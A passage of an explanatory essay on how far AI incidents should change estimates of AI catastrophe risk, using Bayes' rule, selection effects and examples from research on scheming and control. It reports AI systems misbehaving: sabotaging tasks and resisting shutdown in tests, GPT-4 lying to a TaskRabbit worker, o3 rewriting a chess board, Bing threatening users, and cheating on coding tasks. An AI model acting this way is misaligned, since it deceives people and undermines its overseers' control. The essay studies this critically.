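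Percentages can hide the effect of a concrete example on people whose estimates start near zero. A story could raise someone's estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a thousandfold increase, and the person might still answer 0 per cent. In Rethink Priorities' earlier survey, 13 per cent of respondents said there was no chance of extinction from AI. An experiment that used only percentages could therefore miss a large change among the people campaigners most want to persuade.

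Even careful respondents may have a different event in mind from the one the researcher meant. The tournament's questions treated humanity as extinct if its population fell to about 5,000, which would mean that 99.99994 per cent of people alive today had died. A reader who replied to Morris suspected that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99 and 99.99 per cent, which would leave at least 800,000 survivors.

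Pollsters can ask people directly what they would do about the risk. Karger thinks forecasters who disagree about the size of a risk might still support many of the same policies. Someone who answers 2 per cent on one form and 1 in 30 million on another might want the same safety laws both times.

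## When is an example good evidence for a wider risk?

An example is good evidence for a wider risk when we would be more likely to see it if the risk were real than if it weren't. A chatbot's factual error is about as likely either way, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. A model that sabotages its task in a fair test should change the estimate more. It is harder to judge a danger that has no examples.

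### How much should a story count?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. Its simplest version uses odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

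likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, which means the ratio of the first probability to the second is above 1.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI, which is odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The reader then sees a news story about an AI failure.

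| Likelihood ratio of the story | Odds afterwards | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely either way) | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 0.063 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.158 | 13.6% |

A story with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's estimate, however shocking it is. After a story with a ratio of 3, this reader should still think that people will probably keep control, and it would take a ratio of 19 to bring the estimate to 50 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 in 10 million should move only to about 3 in 10 million after a story with a ratio of 3. Two people can therefore respond correctly to the same story and still disagree widely.

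By this standard, a judgment is biased if it shifts more or less than the likelihood ratio justifies. People who use the availability heuristic are likely to make this mistake, because how easily a case comes to mind is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio. But nobody knows the true ratio for a story such as Bowen Wan's, so if an experiment found that reading about her death raised people's estimates from 5 to 6 per cent, we couldn't say whether they had overreacted.

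Researchers can still catch some mistakes. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, people who read about one tragic death raised their estimates of how common unrelated misfortunes were. They overreacted, because one death is almost no evidence of how common other kinds of misfortune are.

### Comparing four examples

An example can inform an argument only if it includes something the argument depends on. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, illustrate this with a rocket aimed straight at the Moon. A critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the dispute, because it leaves out the movement the critic's objection depends on.

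Kovarik and his colleagues apply this test to formal models of AI, but it also works for real incidents. The argument for extinction that they examine has four steps:

1. People specify an AI system's goals imperfectly.
2. A system that pursues a flawed goal has reasons to take resources and disrupt its surroundings.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone.
4. A sufficiently powerful system would get around any restrictions.

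The table uses this argument to compare four examples. The likelihood ratios are invented, and represent how strongly each example supports the claim that people will lose control of AI.

| Example | What it shares with misalignment or loss of control | What it lacks | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot states a false fact | Its developers did not intend the answer and failed to prevent it | A harmful goal, or resistance to correction | 1 |
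| A self-driving car kills someone | A machine acts before people can step in | A goal that conflicts with its makers', or a way to stop them withdrawing it | 1.05 |
| A criminal uses a deepfake in a scam | AI helps to deceive someone | Misalignment, because the AI does what the criminal wants | 1 |
| A model sabotages its task in a test | The model works against people to reach a goal | The power to stop its testers from ending the test | 1.2 to 3 |

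Chatbots' factual errors are weak evidence that later systems will escape human control, because chatbots would make them either way and most readers already know about them. A crash such as Cruise's could be slightly stronger evidence for someone who imagines people losing control by handing decisions to fast machines.

The value of a sabotage test depends on how researchers set it up. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that many such tests push a model towards bad behaviour and have no proper comparison condition. Some researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. The model might waver in the same way over a harmless choice between two desserts if its instructions favoured one and other information favoured the other.

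Suppose a researcher designs a scenario to provoke sabotage. The probability of seeing it might be 90 per cent if people are going to lose control of AI and 75 per cent if they aren't, a ratio of 1.2. In a scenario without such pressure, the figures might be 30 and 10 per cent, a ratio of 3. Sabotage in the second scenario is stronger evidence, because harmless systems would be much less likely to produce it. The July 2026 test falls between these cases, because nobody told the agents to attack outsiders but the testers had switched off safeguards.

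### The cases that nobody reports

News outlets report attacks and crashes but not the days without them. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for this kind of selection. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them mostly numbers that agreed with their guess, as they knew it would.

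Suppose the computer draws 130, 110, 150, 130, 70 and 50. A participant sees the first 130 and guesses that the average is high. The computer then shows the other three high numbers and hides the two low ones. The four visible numbers add up to 520, an average of 130. But each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70. The best estimate of the overall average is therefore (520 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110.

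Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. A reminder about the hidden numbers roughly halved this neglect, which suggests many people hadn't thought about them. Readers of AI news have a harder task, because they usually don't know how many uneventful cases are missing.

How much we can learn from a failure depends on the number of trials. Suppose we want to know whether a dangerous kind of failure happens once in 100 uses or once in 10 million. If it happens in a test of 100 runs, that is strong evidence for the higher rate, because the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 63 per cent at that rate and 0.001 per cent at the lower one. If it happens somewhere among 100 million uses, we learn almost nothing about which rate is right, because at least one failure was practically certain either way.

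Researchers also choose which cases to publicise. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded another chimpanzee's exchanges in full and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

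A well-known AI story has a similar weakness. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit that it was blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

One well-documented lie is enough to show that a model can lie, but not how often it would lie in ordinary use. A frequency is more useful. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong program, though that figure applies only to the conditions of the test.

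Selection can also hide failures. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, so the public may hear too little about some kinds of failure and too much about others.

Repeated coverage can also make an example seem like stronger evidence than it is. In the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), many people counted the same information more than once when it reached them by several routes. Suppose five newspapers cover one death, and the story has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A reader who treats the reports as five separate deaths multiplies the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which raises an estimate of 5 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Counting the death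 once would raise it to only 5.9 per cent.

### Do today's failures have the same cause as a catastrophe would?

Small failures could be a warning of large ones if both have the same cause. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour, and the reward may not match what they want. In a boat-racing game called *Coast Runners*, for example, an AI system learned to go round in circles. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the tests but accept that flawed rewards often produce unwanted behaviour and could in theory lead to deception or attempts to gain power.

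Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's antisemitic posts as signs that AI systems develop drives their makers didn't choose. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that humans behave in all these ways too, and that such behaviour is rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI every day. They also argue that developers can find and repair such faults, as engineers did with cars and planes. The three founded an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer, but the history of cars and planes supports their point about repair.

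The best reply is that repair works only when people notice a failure and survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that advanced AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. In their account, engineers can test their ideas and correct mistakes while a system is too weak to defeat its makers ("before"), but their methods must already work once a system could kill everyone ("after"). If so, a record of successful repairs to weak systems might be poor evidence about strong ones.

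If the behaviour of today's AI systems is weak evidence about later ones, that applies to bad behaviour as well as good. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of citing bad behaviour as a warning while dismissing good behaviour as uninformative.

It can be reasonable, up to a point, to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. Companies train chatbots to be friendly, so we would expect friendliness whatever other goals a system had. Suppose serious misbehaviour would appear in 3 per cent of tests if AI is on course to escape human control, and in 1 per cent if it isn't. A test that finds misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A test that finds none has a ratio of 97/99, or about 0.98, which lowers a 5 per cent estimate of the risk only to 4.9 per cent.

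Harmless conversations are some evidence that AI is safe, but millions of them with one model don't add up to near certainty, because they all depend on the same training and so aren't independent evidence. Counting them separately is like counting five reports of one death as five deaths.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp gap between AI that is easy to shut down and AI that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. AI systems might spend years at a similar level of power, and people could learn from their failures during that time. This is the best reply to the claim that present failures differ in kind from those of more powerful systems, but it depends on the failures being visible. People would notice clumsy resistance to control, but they might get no warning from a system that hid its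 intentions well.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Present harms could also matter because they are part of how a catastrophe happens. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

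Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, automation has destroyed many jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information start rioting, and governments fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

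On this account, a deepfake scam can contribute to an existential catastrophe even though the AI system did exactly what its user wanted. The scam is therefore relevant to existential risk, but it isn't evidence of misalignment.

One objection is that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its long-term potential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse could be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

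Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to monitor these harms and build simulations. That is sensible, but until someone does this, we don't know how likely the accumulative route is.

Counting scams won't show whether they are evidence of a wider risk, because fraud could grow for years without weakening anything else. Better evidence would show that one harm makes another worse faster than institutions can repair the damage. Findings on one possible link, whether deepfakes reduce trust in the media, are mixed so far.

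### Risks without precedent

Waiting for a clear example of a risk can be a mistake if the first one would leave no one to learn from it. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Anyone alive to look back would find no human extinction, however dangerous the past had been, so its absence is weak evidence that the risk is low.

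Experience of smaller dangers can make this worse. Yudkowsky cites research on dams and levees, which make floods less frequent and so encourage people to take fewer precautions. When a large flood comes, it causes so much damage that the average yearly loss can be higher than before. Similarly, if companies fix the small faults that users notice, people may become confident in AI systems that have serious faults nobody has found.

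A run of successes is often weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Suppose engineers had initially thought failure rates of one in 25 flights and one in 1,000 were equally likely. The chance of nine successes is 69 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower one. After nine successes, the engineers should still have put the chance of the higher rate at 41 per cent, down from 50.

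*Challenger* also shows why it is hard to act on every warning. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the rubber seals that failed, but they couldn't know that this warning mattered more than others that looked equally serious. As Yudkowsky points out, preventing the disaster would have required them to deal with all of those warnings.

Extinction from AI is even harder to study. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues note that even indirect tests may require building powerful AI, which would add to any danger. A theoretical model that included every important part of the argument might be too complicated to analyse. They conclude that the risk could be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

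This matters for policy because some politicians want evidence of harm before they regulate. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues think such demands can be self-defeating, because governments may need transparency rules to get the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends using simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harms.

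The opposing worry is that people could defend almost any fear if they didn't need examples to support it. Barnett and colleagues compare the fear of AI to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. A poisoner would act just as kindly as a generous colleague, so kindness can't disprove the suspicion, but nobody should believe it without a specific reason. They say the case for AI catastrophe is unfalsifiable if it makes no predictions about systems that exist before the catastrophe.

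Someone who says that loss of control would come without warning can't also treat each new incident as confirmation. If their theory predicts the same behaviour from today's systems as its rivals do, that behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1. The theory could still be true, since some real dangers might give no warning, but their estimate then has to rest on the argument itself, and being untestable doesn't make a weak argument stronger.

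People who fear a catastrophe can avoid this problem by saying in advance what they expect. They might predict that sabotage will become more common as models become more capable, even in tests that put no pressure on them. If sabotage became rarer instead, and researchers had good reason to think the models weren't hiding it, people who made that prediction should lower their estimates of the risk.
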